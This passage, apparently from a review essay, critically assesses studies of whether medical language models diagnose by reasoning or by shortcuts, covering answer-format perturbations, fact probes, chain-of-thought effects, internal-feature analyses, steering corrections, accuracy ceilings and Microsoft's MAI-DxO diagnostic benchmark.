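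For Gemma 3 4B, most of the gap came from the order of the options. In 14 cases, it chose B when the correct answer was C, but gave the correct advice in free text. When the researchers tested the other 23 orderings of the four options, its average accuracy rose to 69.8%, close to its free-text score. The model did not favour any one position across these orderings, so something about the original layout, rather than a general preference for the letter B, pushed it towards a particular recommendation. Reordering the options changed the other two models' scores by less than 3 points, so their gaps need another explanation.

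Free text also allowed answers that the option letters could not express. In four cases, Gemma 3 12B gave conditional advice, such as going to an emergency department only if the patient's blood pressure was above a stated threshold. A clinician judged three of the four answers appropriate. These answers did not cause the gap, because the judges still matched each of them to an acceptable level.

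Fraile Navarro and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal representation whether the case was an emergency. While the model was reading the case, the classifier's AUROC was 0.95 or higher in both formats. Just before the model answered, the AUROC fell to about 0.8 in Gemma 3 12B and to chance in Qwen3-8B. The researchers conclude that the format effect probably arises when the model selects its answer, not when it reads the case.

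The evidence for this is indirect. These models process text from left to right, and the case came before the options, so the options could not have affected how the models represented the case as they processed it. The later fall in AUROC also occurred in free text, so it can't by itself explain why the two formats gave different answers. Altering internal features associated with the format in Gemma 3 4B changed at most 2 of its 60 answers. The evidence is stronger for the behavioural result that a failure measured with lettered options may not occur when the same model gives its advice in words, and vice versa.

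### Consistency across seven versions

One altered format can mislead in either direction, so Cocchieri and colleagues combined several. Besides the standard question, the "none" version, the one asking for the three wrong options and the one without options, they moved the correct answer to position D, removed the letters, and replaced the letters with Roman numerals. Their stricter score, ReAcc, counts a question only if the model is right in all seven versions. If $\hat{o}_{ip}$ is the model's answer to version $p$ of question $i$, and $o_i^*$ is the correct answer, then:

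$$\text{ReAcc} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\prod_{p=1}^{7}\mathbf{1}[\hat{o}_{ip} = o_i^*]$$

A second score, ReCon, is the percentage of questions on which the model gives the same answer every time, right or wrong. On MedQA, GPT-5-mini scored 65.9% on ReAcc and 68.2% on ReCon, compared with 94.4% accuracy on the standard questions.

ReAcc cannot exceed a model's score on the hardest version, which for GPT-5-mini was the "none" version, at 72.4%. Without that version, its ReAcc rises to 81.9%, so much of the apparent unreliability comes from the one change that alters the task. Some of the rest may be random variation, because the reasoning models answered each version only once, at settings that allow their output to vary. Asking the standard question seven times would show how much of it is random.

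Replacing the option letters with Roman numerals, one of the harmless changes, reportedly lowered GPT-5-mini's accuracy from 82.5% to 67.8% on MedMCQA, a set of Indian entrance exam questions. Asking it to pick out the three wrong options lowered it by only 1 point. Yet the paper describes Roman numerals as often the most stable format. The two sets of figures may have been swapped for OpenAI's models, so the drop with Roman numerals is weak evidence of sensitivity to labels.

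### What the options reveal without the case

Cocchieri and colleagues also ran a partial-input baseline, hiding the question and showing only the four options. On MedQA, GPT-5-mini chose the correct option 44.1% of the time, GPT-OSS-120B 39.0% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 38.8%, compared with 25% for guessing. The models may have beaten guessing because the options differ in style or plausibility, or because they had memorized some questions and could identify them from their distinctive options. In either case, a sizeable minority of correct answers don't require the patient's details. GPT-5-mini was still 90.1% accurate when given the case without the options, so these results don't mean that the models ignore those details when they have them.

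ReAcc falls sharply when the question is hidden, to 1.9% for GPT-5-mini. The researchers take this as proof that the model's correct guesses are fragile, but a model that doesn't know the question can't tell from three wrong options and "none" that the right answer is missing. GPT-5-mini scored 3.5% when the question was hidden and "none" replaced the right answer, so its ReAcc had to be low.

Surface cues in the answer options seem to explain little of the models' high scores on recent exams. García-Hidalgo (2026) tested GPT-5.2 and three Claude 4.5 models on 839 questions from Spain's January 2026 exams for specialty training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. The best of 12 configurations, which included different prompts and reasoning settings, scored 94.8%. A classifier that used only surface features of the options scored 34.4%, about the same as always picking the longest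 option (34.6%). The models were not clearly more accurate on questions where such features pointed to the correct answer.

The exams took place after these models were released, so the models could not have memorised the questions in training. The 94.8% score is therefore stronger evidence of ability than a similar score on MedQA. The options may still contain subtler cues, because a classifier that measures features such as length can't detect when one option is medically more plausible than the others. Giving a language model only the options, as in *ReMedQA*, would be a stricter check.

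García-Hidalgo also compared which questions were difficult for people and for models. The correlation between human and model difficulty was 0.40, but a simulation showed it should have been about 0.63 if the models were simply stronger candidates on the same scale. The models evidently have partly different weaknesses from human candidates, as DeepSeek-R1 did from physicians on mARC-QA. This is a reason not to interpret a model's exam score like a doctor's, but it doesn't show that the model is matching patterns.

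A model can also score well without correctly ruling out the other options. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) asked open models to explain each option in questions from earlier Spanish medical exams. The models often chose the correct answer but gave a wrong reason for rejecting another option, and they were no less confident in those answers. Asking for explanations also changed the answers, lowering Gemma-3-27B's accuracy from 77% to 62%. The explanations may therefore misrepresent how the model answers when it only has to choose a letter.

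### Questions with images

Removing images is another test, because a question about a scan or a skin lesion should be harder without the picture. Leading models can sometimes guess the answer even when the image or another key input is missing. In the Spanish exams, the models did worse on questions with images than on other questions. The odds ratio for a correct answer was 0.33 when they received the image and 0.11 when they did not.

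If the models had answered 95% of the other questions correctly, these ratios would correspond to about 86% with the image and 68% without it. These percentages are illustrative, but the 95% assumption is realistic because the 12 configurations averaged about 93% over all questions. The gap suggests that the images helped, but reliably measuring how much would require the same models to answer the same questions with and without them.

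An accuracy of 68% without the image would still be far above guessing. The model could be using a shortcut, such as choosing the disease that exam writers most often illustrate. But the text may also describe the patient well enough for a doctor to make the diagnosis without the image. Clinicians would need to sort the questions by whether they require the image. For those that do, the right response without it is "unsure", as the neuroradiologist answered about the reduced brain scans, but most exam questions don't offer that option.

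As with counterfactual pairs of written cases, replacing the image with one that supports a different option would be more informative, provided that the text fits both images.

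## Checking the steps between findings and answer

Changing the question shows which inputs an answer depends on, but not which step failed when the answer is wrong. The model may have lacked a medical fact, or it may have known the fact but not applied it to the patient. Researchers have therefore tried to examine the steps between the findings and the answer by testing the necessary facts separately, reading the chain of thought and measuring activity inside the model.

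### Testing the facts separately

Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2025), in *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation*, paired 40 short reasoning problems with tests of the facts they depend on. As in MedNLI, the model reads a premise and decides whether it makes a statement true ("entailment"), makes it false ("contradiction") or leaves it open ("neutral"). In one problem, the premise describes a 68-year-old woman with diabetes and severe kidney disease who takes 1,000 mg of metformin twice a day. The statement is that the treatment should control her blood sugar, reduce her cardiovascular risk and protect her kidneys.

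The official answer is "contradiction", because metformin can cause a dangerous build-up of lactic acid in people whose kidneys work this badly. A separate probe is a true-or-false question about whether the dose is contraindicated for this reason, and a control probe uses the opposite claim.

A model that passes the probe but fails the problem had the fact but did not use it. If it was using a shortcut, its wrong answers should also follow some surface feature. In another problem, 20 of 70 patients in a trial had pain at the injection site and 3 had a heart attack. In one response, the model agreed that the pain posed the highest risk because its percentage was the highest.

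Jullien and colleagues gave six models each problem ten times, with and without a request to reason step by step. They report average accuracy of 91.8% on the probes and 25% on the problems, but averaging the scores they list for each model gives 21% on the problems. The table gives averages calculated from those scores, in percent.

| Type of problem | Probes, six models | Problems, six models | Problems, o3 | Problems, Llama 3.2 3B |
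|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the evidence show that a treatment works? | 92.9 | 46.2 | 72.5 | 18.0 |
| Do the drug, dose and patient fit together? | 96.1 | 4.6 | 0.0 | 7.5 |
| Does the evidence support the stated diagnosis? | 93.0 | 24.2 | 17.5 | 30.0 |
| Which risk is most serious? | 85.8 | 9.4 | 0.0 | 26.0 |

Jullien and colleagues conclude that the models have the clinical knowledge but lack the structured internal representations needed to apply it. The scores give reason to doubt this. A model that could not do the problems should score near 33%, the expected result of guessing among three labels. OpenAI's o3 scored 0% on two of the four types of problem, which means it gave a different label from the official one every time. Llama 3.2 3B, by far the weaker model, beat o3 on three of the four types.

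Either a shared shortcut or questionable labels could cause this. Metformin would probably still lower the woman's blood sugar, even though it is dangerous for her, so "neutral" is a defensible answer. In another problem, 8 of 20 wounds healed within two weeks of treatment with a silver cream, and the statement says that the cream speeds healing. Without a comparison group, we can't tell whether it does. The template for these problems gives "contradiction" as the answer, but the paper's discussion treats "neutral" as correct. If the scoring followed the template, models lost marks for correct answers.

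The probes are also easier than the problems for reasons unrelated to knowledge. They have only two possible answers, and they point out the relevant fact, which the model has to identify on its own in the problem. Many of the false probes contain extreme phrases such as "no risk" or "completely ruled out", so a classifier given only the probe might do well. The results are reasonable evidence that models sometimes fail to apply a fact they can recognise, but the size of the gap is unreliable.

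### Sorting questions by the skill they need

Existing exam questions can also be sorted by whether they mainly test knowledge or reasoning. *Reasoning or Knowledge* (Thapa, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a classifier on questions already labeled this way and applied it to 11 medical benchmarks. The classifier labeled only 32.8% of the questions as reasoning-heavy. HuatuoGPT-o1 answered 56.9% of the knowledge-heavy questions correctly and 44.8% of the reasoning-heavy ones. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 77.0% and 68.9%.

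The two groups of questions differ in more than the skill they require. Reasoning-heavy questions are much longer, and word count alone predicted the label correctly 72% of the time, compared with 81% for the classifier. Reasoning-heavy questions may also depend on rarer facts, so without a separate test of those facts, a wrong answer could still be due to missing knowledge.

Merenda, Gómez-Pérez and Rigau (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason Like Doctors?*, divided reasoning more finely when they evaluated 77 models. They labelled 150 questions by whether the solution requires abduction (finding a hypothesis that explains the findings), deduction (working out what follows from a hypothesis), both in sequence, or induction (inferring a general rule from observations). Only o3 scored above 50% in three of the four categories, and every model did poorly on induction.

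All 50 induction questions come from PubMedQA, which asks yes/no/maybe questions about research abstracts, so the result could reflect a weakness in induction or a weakness on that dataset. The benchmark that supplied the questions also kept only those that fewer than half of earlier systems had answered correctly, which makes very low scores likely. Llama 3.3 70B scored 16.3% on the 100 hardest MedQA questions, below the 23.0% from random choice, although it scored 83.1% on the much larger MedQA sample in *ReMedQA*.

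One of the paper's examples does show where an inference failed. A young man's lips and tongue swell after a football hits him in the face. He has had similar episodes before and has no rash. A physician recognises hereditary angioedema, in which the body lacks a protein that limits swelling, and chooses fresh frozen plasma, which supplies that protein. Llama 3.3 70B chose epinephrine, the usual treatment for a severe allergic reaction.

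The model's explanation mentions that plasma can help in hereditary angioedema, so the model had the relevant fact. It did not infer the hereditary form from the earlier episodes, the minor injury and the missing rash. A shortcut from "swollen tongue" to "epinephrine" would produce the same error. To test for this shortcut, researchers could add a second patient with hives after eating peanuts, for whom epinephrine is correct, and check whether the model chooses different treatments for the two patients.

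### Does writing out the steps help?

Asking for a chain of thought, which seems to show a model's steps directly, can change the answer. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) compared direct answers with step-by-step ones for 95 models on 87 tasks in nine languages. With step-by-step reasoning, the average score was lower for 82 of the models (86.3%). GPT-4o lost 3.5 points, DeepSeek-R1 2.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 1.6, while weaker models generally lost more. The other 13 models improved by at most 2.2 points.

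These tasks use real clinical text, but many require little diagnosis. They include extracting named items from a record and summarising it. Scores depend on an exact structure or on overlap with a reference text. A long preamble may make a model more likely to depart from the required output without worsening its medical judgement.

The losses were larger when models wrote more. Compared with direct answers to the same cases, GPT-4o's score fell by about 5% on the cases with the shortest chains of thought and about 15% on those with the longest. Harder cases tend to produce longer text, but difficulty alone doesn't explain the pattern, because both methods were tested on the same cases. The losses were smaller when the chain of thought used more of the medical concepts in the record. Both findings are correlations, and a model may write more because it has already made a mistake.

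Exam questions gave the opposite result. Thapa and colleagues found that step-by-step prompting raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 48.4% to 56.9% on knowledge-heavy questions, but only from 36.0% to 40.7% on reasoning-heavy ones. If the written steps helped mainly by supporting inference, accuracy should have risen more on the reasoning-heavy questions. The steps may also help a model recall facts.

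The effect of a chain of thought on the score is weak evidence of whether the model reasons. A model that relied on a shortcut would tend to give the same answer with or without the steps, and would fit any steps it wrote to that answer. A model that can combine findings without writing anything down would behave in much the same way.

Changing the text that comes before the answer is more informative. Thapa and colleagues started each model's reply with a wrong answer and a remark that it was unsure and should think more, then let the model continue. A model that works from the findings should recover. The accuracy of OpenAI's o4-mini barely changed, from 74.4% to 74.3%, and DeepSeek-R1's fell only from 71.7% to 68.0%. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on a medical reasoning dataset called MedReason fell from 50.4% to 24.4%. It often gave the suggested answer even though the added text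 contained no medical evidence, as would be expected of a model using a shortcut.

### Correct diagnoses in the chain of thought

Some wrong answers follow a chain of thought that contains the correct diagnosis. Ajmal M. and colleagues, who removed clues from 40 rare cases, also searched the "Thinking" section of each failed response for the correct disease. They found it in 68.6% of GPT-4o-mini's failures and 44.0% of HuatuoGPT-o1's, and call this a "reasoning-to-output mismatch".

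The 68.6% is 59 of the 86 wrong answers, which is about 30% of all 200 responses. More importantly, the prompt told the models to list three to five possible diagnoses and eliminate the unlikely ones, so the correct disease would often appear as a candidate that the model then rejected. A doctor who considers a clot in the lung but wrongly settles on pneumonia has weighed the evidence badly, but the final answer still matches the reasoning.

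In a real mismatch, the chain of thought would conclude that the patient has one disease and the final answer would name another. A shortcut could produce this if, for example, the model wrote an argument from the findings towards cord compression but answered ALS because of riluzole, without mentioning the drug. Searching for the name of the correct disease can't detect such cases, but it does separate failures in which the model named the disease and rejected it from those in which it never named it. GPT-4o-mini never named the correct disease in 27 failures, and HuatuoGPT-o1 never did in 56.

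Clinicians also rated how well each response justified its diagnosis, on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4o-mini never scored below 0.5, even when its diagnosis was wrong, so it could evidently write a fairly convincing case for a disease the patient did not have.

### When good diagnoses come with good explanations

In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026) treat the quality of models' explanations as evidence against pattern-matching. They tested ten models on clinical notes, laboratory results, scans and radiology reports from 300 patients at a public hospital in Johannesburg. Pairs of specialists agreed on a reference diagnosis for each patient. A jury of three language models scored each response from 1 to 5 for its diagnosis and, separately, for its clinical reasoning.

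The two scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 and always differed by less than three points. Bassett and colleagues say the full question is beyond the scope of their study, but conclude that this close link "rules out superficial pattern-matching".

Diagnosis and reasoning scores can be strongly correlated even when the reasoning did not lead to the diagnoses. Suppose a model diagnoses 100 patients entirely from the drugs on their medication lists, then writes a textbook justification for each disease it has chosen. If it is right about 80 patients, those 80 explanations will cite the findings an expert would cite and score well. The other 20 will support the wrong disease and score badly. The two scores will therefore be almost perfectly correlated.

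The correlation would appear whether the explanations produced the diagnoses or clear-cut cases were easier both to diagnose and to explain. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would have to change the explanation and see whether the diagnosis changes, or change the drug list and see whether the explanation ever mentions the list's influence.

The scoring method may have strengthened the correlation. The same jury gave both scores. It saw the response and the reference diagnosis but not the patient's record or the specialists' reasoning, so it could not check whether the findings cited in an explanation were real or whether the model had ignored something important. An explanation of the correct diagnosis would therefore usually look sound to the jury.

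Language models can also be lenient judges of reasoning. When Ajmal M. and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to judge responses that clinicians had failed, it passed 15.5% of the wrong diagnoses but 97.0% of the faulty comparisons between possible diagnoses. The Johannesburg jury used stronger models, and its reasoning scores correlated at 0.66 with the specialists' scores. These scores may well be useful for ranking responses, but they can't show how a model reached its diagnosis.

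In the same study, the researchers at first accidentally supplied the radiology reports as images too small to read, though the scans were intact. With readable reports, six of the seven models compared scored higher overall, by 0.09 to 0.37 points out of 5. Most of the models were therefore using the radiologist's written interpretation as well as, or instead of, their own reading of the scans. Since such a report may name the diagnosis, a high score in this study doesn't necessarily mean that a model inferred the answer from the scans.

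### Looking inside the model

Each layer of a language model turns the previous layer's output into a new set of numbers. Researchers look for patterns in these numbers, called features, that correspond to recognisable concepts. They can then strengthen or suppress a feature to see whether the model's answer changes.

Researchers at Anthropic applied this approach to a diagnostic question in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the case of a woman 30 weeks pregnant with pain in the upper right abdomen, a headache, nausea, high blood pressure and mildly raised liver enzymes. When they asked for one more symptom to check, the model suggested visual disturbances. These are a sign of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the question did not name. Features associated with pre-eclampsia were active inside the model. When the researchers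 suppressed them, the model instead suggested decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder or bile duct problem.

If the model had gone straight from "pregnant" and "blood pressure" to "visual disturbances", suppressing the pre-eclampsia features should have made little difference. The experiment is therefore good evidence of an intermediate step in this case. It doesn't show how many of the findings contributed to that step, or how often the model diagnoses other patients the same way.

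Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, looked for such representations on a larger scale. They used 11 open models from the Qwen and Gemma families and 8,617 discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV, each labelled with one of 17 broad disease categories. They extracted features from each note with a sparse autoencoder, which describes a layer's activity using a small number of active features. For each category $C$, they took the average feature activity in that category's notes and subtracted the average in all other notes. They then converted the difference back into the layer's activations to get a direction $v_C$.

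In the Qwen models, the best single feature for each category separated that category's notes from the others with an AUC of 0.80–0.92. A feature could do this by responding to disease names or note length, so the researchers counted how many of the ten best features for each category were active on other kinds of text. The table shows the range across five Qwen models.

| Text | Active features out of 10 |
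|---|---|
| Full discharge summary from the category | 10 |
| Name of a disease alone | 2.0–2.7 |
| Title of the category alone | 1.3–2.9 |
| Full discharge summary from a neighbouring category | 0.3–0.6 |
| Sentences about geography, sport or food | 0–0.02 |

Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that the features respond to the clinical situation and not just to vocabulary. The neighbouring summaries are also full notes but barely activate the features, so length is unlikely to explain the activation. This control is indirect, because the researchers did not match the notes for length and had chosen the features for their ability to tell the categories apart.

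The control for disease names is weaker. A name by itself activates only two or three of the features, but the others might respond to the same name inside a longer note, or to a drug that implies the disease. A stronger control would delete the disease names from a full summary, but this test is missing. If a model relied on the names, the features would stop activating even though the symptoms and test results were still there.

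The researchers also tested whether the model uses these directions. While it chose a category from a lettered list, they added a multiple of the correct category's direction, scaled to unit length, to the activity $h$ in one layer:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\hat{v}_C$$

In the four Qwen models that could do the task reasonably well, this raised the probability of the correct letter by 4 to 7 percentage points. Random directions of the same strength had a much smaller effect. The directions were nearly unrelated to those that raise the probability of an answer letter directly, so the effect was not just a push towards a particular letter. In the Gemma models, the gains were below 2 points, and for two of the six they could have been zero.

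Adding the correct category's direction in effect gives the model a hint. The gain shows that later layers can use the category, but not that the model had worked it out from the patient's findings. The discharge summaries in this test still contained the "Discharge Diagnosis" section, so the model could have copied the disease from there. The published prompt also lists 11 of the 17 categories with the wrong range of diagnosis codes, which could have caused errors in models that have learned the codes. For example, it lists circulatory diseases with the codes for respiratory ones.

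II-Medical-8B, a medical version of Qwen, gave the same letter for about 98% of the notes and was right only 6.2% of the time, yet its internal activity separated the categories very clearly. A poor score can therefore come from the last step, when the model turns what it has represented into an answer. Fraile Navarro and colleagues suggested the same for triage advice.

### Reducing reliance on a spurious feature

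If researchers know that a feature should not matter, they can try to correct the errors it causes. Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, asked Llama 3.1 8B whether discharge summaries showed each of 16 diseases, once with the patient described as male and once as female. The answer changed in 25.1% of cases overall, ranging from 9.7% for gout to 53.5% for hypertension. The gender word in the prompt changed but the note did not, so one version may have contradicted the note. That contradiction should not affect whether the note documents hypertension.

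Their correction uses the way the model's preference develops from layer to layer. At each layer $\ell$, they calculate the margin between the scores for the two answers:

$$m_\ell = z_\ell[\text{Yes}] - z_\ell[\text{No}]$$

They then compare the margin at an early layer with the margin at the last one:

- If both favour the same answer and the preference has grown by more than a set amount, the method pushes the model towards that answer.
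- If both favour "Yes" but the preference has not grown enough, it pushes towards "No".
- Otherwise, it leaves the answer alone.

The method corrected 17.7% of the wrong answers and made 1.3% of the correct ones wrong. The share of answers that changed with gender fell from 25.1% to 21.5% overall and from 53.5% to 38.0% for hypertension, but it rose for two of the 16 diseases.

The method corrected 19.8% of the errors that depended on the gender word but only 4.9% of the others, which is the best evidence that it acts on gender-related errors. An equal push towards the correct answer fixed 13.7% of the gender-related errors and 14.8% of the rest, so the gender-related errors were not simply easier to reverse. However, the method adjusts only the final scores for "Yes" and "No" without finding or removing the influence of gender inside the model, so it can't show how that influence arose.

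Asking the same model to reason step by step corrected more errors (35.7%) but made 47.5% of the correct answers wrong. Some of these new errors may be due to formatting, since Sakib and colleagues counted a response without a valid answer as wrong.

Models can also infer drug use from mentions of alcohol or smoking, a shortcut with more medical content. Deleting those mentions changed the model's answer in 31.7% of notes before the correction and 16.8% after it. Not all of the remaining changes are mistakes, because people who smoke or drink heavily are more likely to use drugs. But the task was to report what the note documents about drug use, not to infer it from smoking or drinking.

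## What a fall in accuracy can and cannot show

Many of these experiments end in the same way. Researchers remove or change part of a case, the model's accuracy falls, and they conclude that it was using a shortcut. That conclusion rests on three assumptions:

- The removal caused the fall, not chance, a different prompt or damaged text.
- The rest of the case still supports the correct diagnosis well enough for a good diagnostician to reach it.
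- The model relied on the removed item more than the evidence justified.

Some researchers go further and conclude that the model can't reason about such cases. That follows only if the model also has no other way of reaching the diagnosis. Repeated runs, paired tests and controls such as inserting blank space can show whether removing the feature caused the fall in accuracy, but the other assumptions are harder to check.

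### The accuracy ceiling

The accuracy ceiling is the best accuracy any method could reach from the information left in the input. It is usually below 100%, because two patients with identical findings can have different diseases. If $X$ is the information in a case, the best method always picks the most probable disease $d$, and its accuracy, averaged over patients, is:

$$A^*(X) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_d P(d \mid X)\right]$$

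If an edit reduces $X$ to $X'$, then $A^*(X') \le A^*(X)$, since a method that sees the complete case can always ignore the extra information. The ceiling stays the same only if the removed item never changes which disease is most probable. Researchers usually choose an item because it is strongly linked to the diagnosis, so they should expect the ceiling to fall, even when the feature is illegitimate. For example, deleting riluzole makes ALS harder to diagnose even for a perfect diagnostician, who would have taken the drug into account.

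Suppose that 1,000 patients each have one of two equally common diseases, and that each record contains a blood test and some other findings. In 500 typical patients, the test points to the correct disease 98% of the time and the other findings 90% of the time. In the other 500, who are less typical, the figures are 92% and 60%. If the two sources err independently, the best method always follows the test and correctly diagnoses about 950 patients (490 + 460). Without the test, it has to use the other findings and correctly diagnoses about 750 (450 + 300).

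| | Complete cases | Without the blood test | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy ceiling | 95% | 75% | 20 |
| Language model | 93% | 70% | 23 |
| Rule that reads only the test | 95% | 50% | 45 |

The language model lost 23 points, but the best possible method would have lost 20. Only the extra 3 points need explaining, and they may be due to chance. With 1,000 cases, the standard error of the 70% score is about 1.4 points. It would be about 3.2 points with 200 cases, which is larger than the 3 points to be explained.

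The rule that uses only the test achieves the highest possible accuracy on complete cases, so accuracy on those cases cannot reveal its weakness. When the test is removed, the rule has to guess, and its accuracy falls 25 points more than the best method's.

Besides subtracting one fall from the other, it is also reasonable to compare how much of the possible gain over guessing the model achieved. Guessing scores 50%. The model gained 43 of a possible 45 points above that on the complete cases (96%), and 20 of a possible 25 on the reduced cases (80%). By this measure, the model is noticeably worse at using the weaker findings than the test, though it clearly does use them.

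### Estimating the ceiling in real cases

Nobody knows the true probabilities for real patients, so researchers need a reference to compare the model with. The most direct one is a group of physicians who diagnose the same reduced cases. The neuroradiologist who answered "unsure" about all 30 reduced brain scans showed that a confident answer was unjustified. The "None of the other answers" study did not include a physician reference.

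Physicians can also score well below the ceiling, because they may not know the disease. The ceiling is at least as high as their score, apart from sampling error, but the change in their score doesn't show how far the ceiling moved. If physicians fall from 80% to 70%, the ceiling may have dropped from 95% to 75%, or it may have been 80% both times.

A strong classifier retrained on the remaining features has the same limitation but can learn from many more cases. Bin Tareaf and colleagues retrained ten classifiers on the heart attack survey, and all ten lost about the same amount of accuracy, so the deletion probably removed useful information rather than just exposing a quirk of one model.

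But the ceiling reflects everything that predicts the label, whether or not a doctor should use it. A retrained classifier can exploit proxies, placeholders and local recording habits. A language model that was never trained on the dataset may not have learned those patterns, so it could score below the classifier without being any worse at medicine.

In a random-removal control, researchers delete the same number of words or features at random, repeat this several times, and compare the average fall in accuracy with the fall from the targeted deletion. If the two are similar, the targeted deletion may have lowered accuracy simply because text was missing. Cho and colleagues did not have this control when they masked discharge words in surgical notes. A larger fall from the targeted deletion shows that the deleted item matters more than an average one, but that would be true of any good clue.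 For example, deleting the wasted tongue from an ALS case should lower accuracy more than deleting a random phrase.

### When accuracy stays the same

Stable accuracy is just as ambiguous. A model may keep its score because it can diagnose the patient from the remaining findings, because it uses a proxy for the deleted feature, or because it has memorized the case. For example, after Liu and colleagues masked the diagnosis words, their classifier still had the drug lists as a possible proxy.

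Researchers can separate these explanations by adding new cases from the same source, further deletions and counterfactual pairs.

Nori and colleagues at Microsoft checked for memorisation by setting aside the 56 most recent of the 304 difficult published cases in their test. These 56 dated from 2024 and 2025, and most appeared after the models' training data ended. The AI systems tended to do better on them than on the full set, so memorisation is unlikely to explain most of their success. The check is incomplete because a minority of the 56 could still have been in the training data.

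### Relying on a feature when it is there

A model that uses a feature when it is present may still do well without it. The language model in the invented example could have copied the blood test in every complete case, yet it scored 70% without the test, when the best possible score was 75%. The fall in accuracy suggests how much a model relies on the removed item, but a study that reports only the fall leaves out the better measure of ability, which is the score on the reduced cases.

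Cognitive scientists make a related distinction between performance, how someone does on a particular test, and competence, the underlying ability. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) applies it to AI models solving abstract puzzles. The models approached and sometimes exceeded human accuracy on text versions of the puzzles. Since a different rule can produce the same correct output, the paper also examines whether the models found the intended abstractions.

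A model can also be more competent than its performance suggests. Microsoft's diagnostic system, the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), has one language model play a panel of five doctors. One ranks the possible diagnoses, one chooses tests, one looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, one watches the cost, and one checks the output. Nori and colleagues compared OpenAI's o3 inside this system with o3 given only a basic prompt.

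One patient, in hospital for alcohol withdrawal, had drunk hand sanitiser. With the basic prompt, o3 focused too narrowly on antibiotic toxicity, ordered a brain scan and an EEG, and reached the wrong diagnosis. Inside MAI-DxO, the same model considered poisons that a patient might find in a hospital, asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests, and got the diagnosis right. So the first failure did not show that o3 lacked the knowledge or could not make the inference. The researchers picked out this single example, but MAI-DxO also raised accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points across models from several companies.

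Researchers who run a removal experiment with a single prompt could mistake a weak score on the reduced cases for a lack of ability. Testing more than one setting helps. *Jev in Medicine* (2026), for example, runs OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol on four medical benchmarks with and without extended reasoning.

### Microsoft's results on very hard cases

If language models could diagnose only from obvious clues, they should do badly when they have to find the clues themselves. In Microsoft's simulation, each case starts with a summary of two or three sentences, and a gatekeeper model reveals more only on request. A diagnostician who doesn't suspect the right kind of disease may never see the decisive result.

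The latest results appeared in *Science* on 22 October 2026, alongside Microsoft AI's announcement, *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). Some cases came from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which publishes them because they are difficult and instructive. The others were a separate set of more typical emergency cases. The table gives the percentage of correct diagnoses reported in EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).

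| | Very hard cases | Emergency cases |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-DxO | 83 | 80 |
| Physicians | 36 with textbooks and online references, 22 without | 47 |

These scores are hard to explain with a few obvious shortcuts. They also show that physicians' accuracy can be a misleading estimate of the highest achievable accuracy, which must be near 83% or higher on the hard cases. But they don't rule out the kind of pattern recognition experienced doctors use, and they don't show which of the requested findings determined each diagnosis.

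Breadth of knowledge probably explains part of the gap. Access to references raised the physicians' accuracy by 14 points, so the cases test knowledge as well as reasoning. The physicians also worked alone. In Nori and colleagues' 2025 version of the study, all 21 were generalists, who in practice would refer many of these patients to a specialist. Nori and colleagues say it is unrealistic to expect any single doctor to master the full range of cases.

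The choice of cases may also help the system. None of the journal patients in the 2025 version was healthy or had a harmless condition, so the researchers could not measure false alarms. A system that had learned to associate medical journal cases with unusual diseases would do better here, but it could order needless tests for ordinary patients. The emergency cases are a useful check, and MAI-DxO's accuracy was almost the same on them.

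A language model also graded each diagnosis as correct or incorrect. This seems to have worked well in the 2025 version, where physicians regraded 112 diagnoses and disagreed with the model's grade on only five. In four of those five, they thought the model's grading was too strict.

The main remaining limit is that all of this took place in a simulation. The gatekeeper answers clearly, but real patients forget things and real results arrive late. As EconoTimes points out, the scores don't show whether MAI-DxO would improve decisions or patients' health in a hospital. Microsoft plans to test it in that setting with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, where patients will talk to the system and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians'.

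### Strong final diagnoses, weak lists of possibilities

*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) reports less favourable results. It tested 21 models on 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. In each case, the model first selects the diseases that belong in the differential diagnosis (the list of plausible explanations), then chooses tests, gives a final diagnosis and plans the treatment. It receives the information for the next stage even if it has just made a mistake.

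Mass General Brigham, the researchers' hospital group, stated in its press release *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* that every model gave the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time but failed on the differential diagnosis more than 80% of the time. The article says only that failure rates on the differential diagnosis "often" exceeded 80%.

Rao and colleagues take the contrast as a sign that models "collapse prematurely onto single answers", while clinicians keep several possibilities open. A model that leapt from a few familiar features to one disease would indeed produce such results. But the scoring could produce much of the contrast by itself. A question counted as a failure unless the model selected every correct option and no incorrect one. If a model judges each option correctly with probability $q$, and its errors are independent, it gets all $k$ options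 right with probability $q^k$. With ten options and $q = 0.85$:

$$0.85^{10} \approx 0.20$$

Such a model would fail 80% of the time even though 85% of its individual judgements were correct. Naming one final diagnosis takes fewer judgements. On the study's main accuracy measure, which seems to give partial credit, scores were about 21 percentage points lower for differential diagnosis than for final diagnosis. That gap is substantial, but much smaller than the gap in failure rates.

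The study did not test physicians, and Rao and colleagues say they did not design it to compare models with humans, so it can't support their contrast between models and clinicians. Doctors might also disagree with the answer key about which diseases belong on an early list. The researchers left reasoning off in models where it was optional, so the scores may understate what those models can do. Only one medical student scored each response. The cases are public, so some models may have seen them in training.

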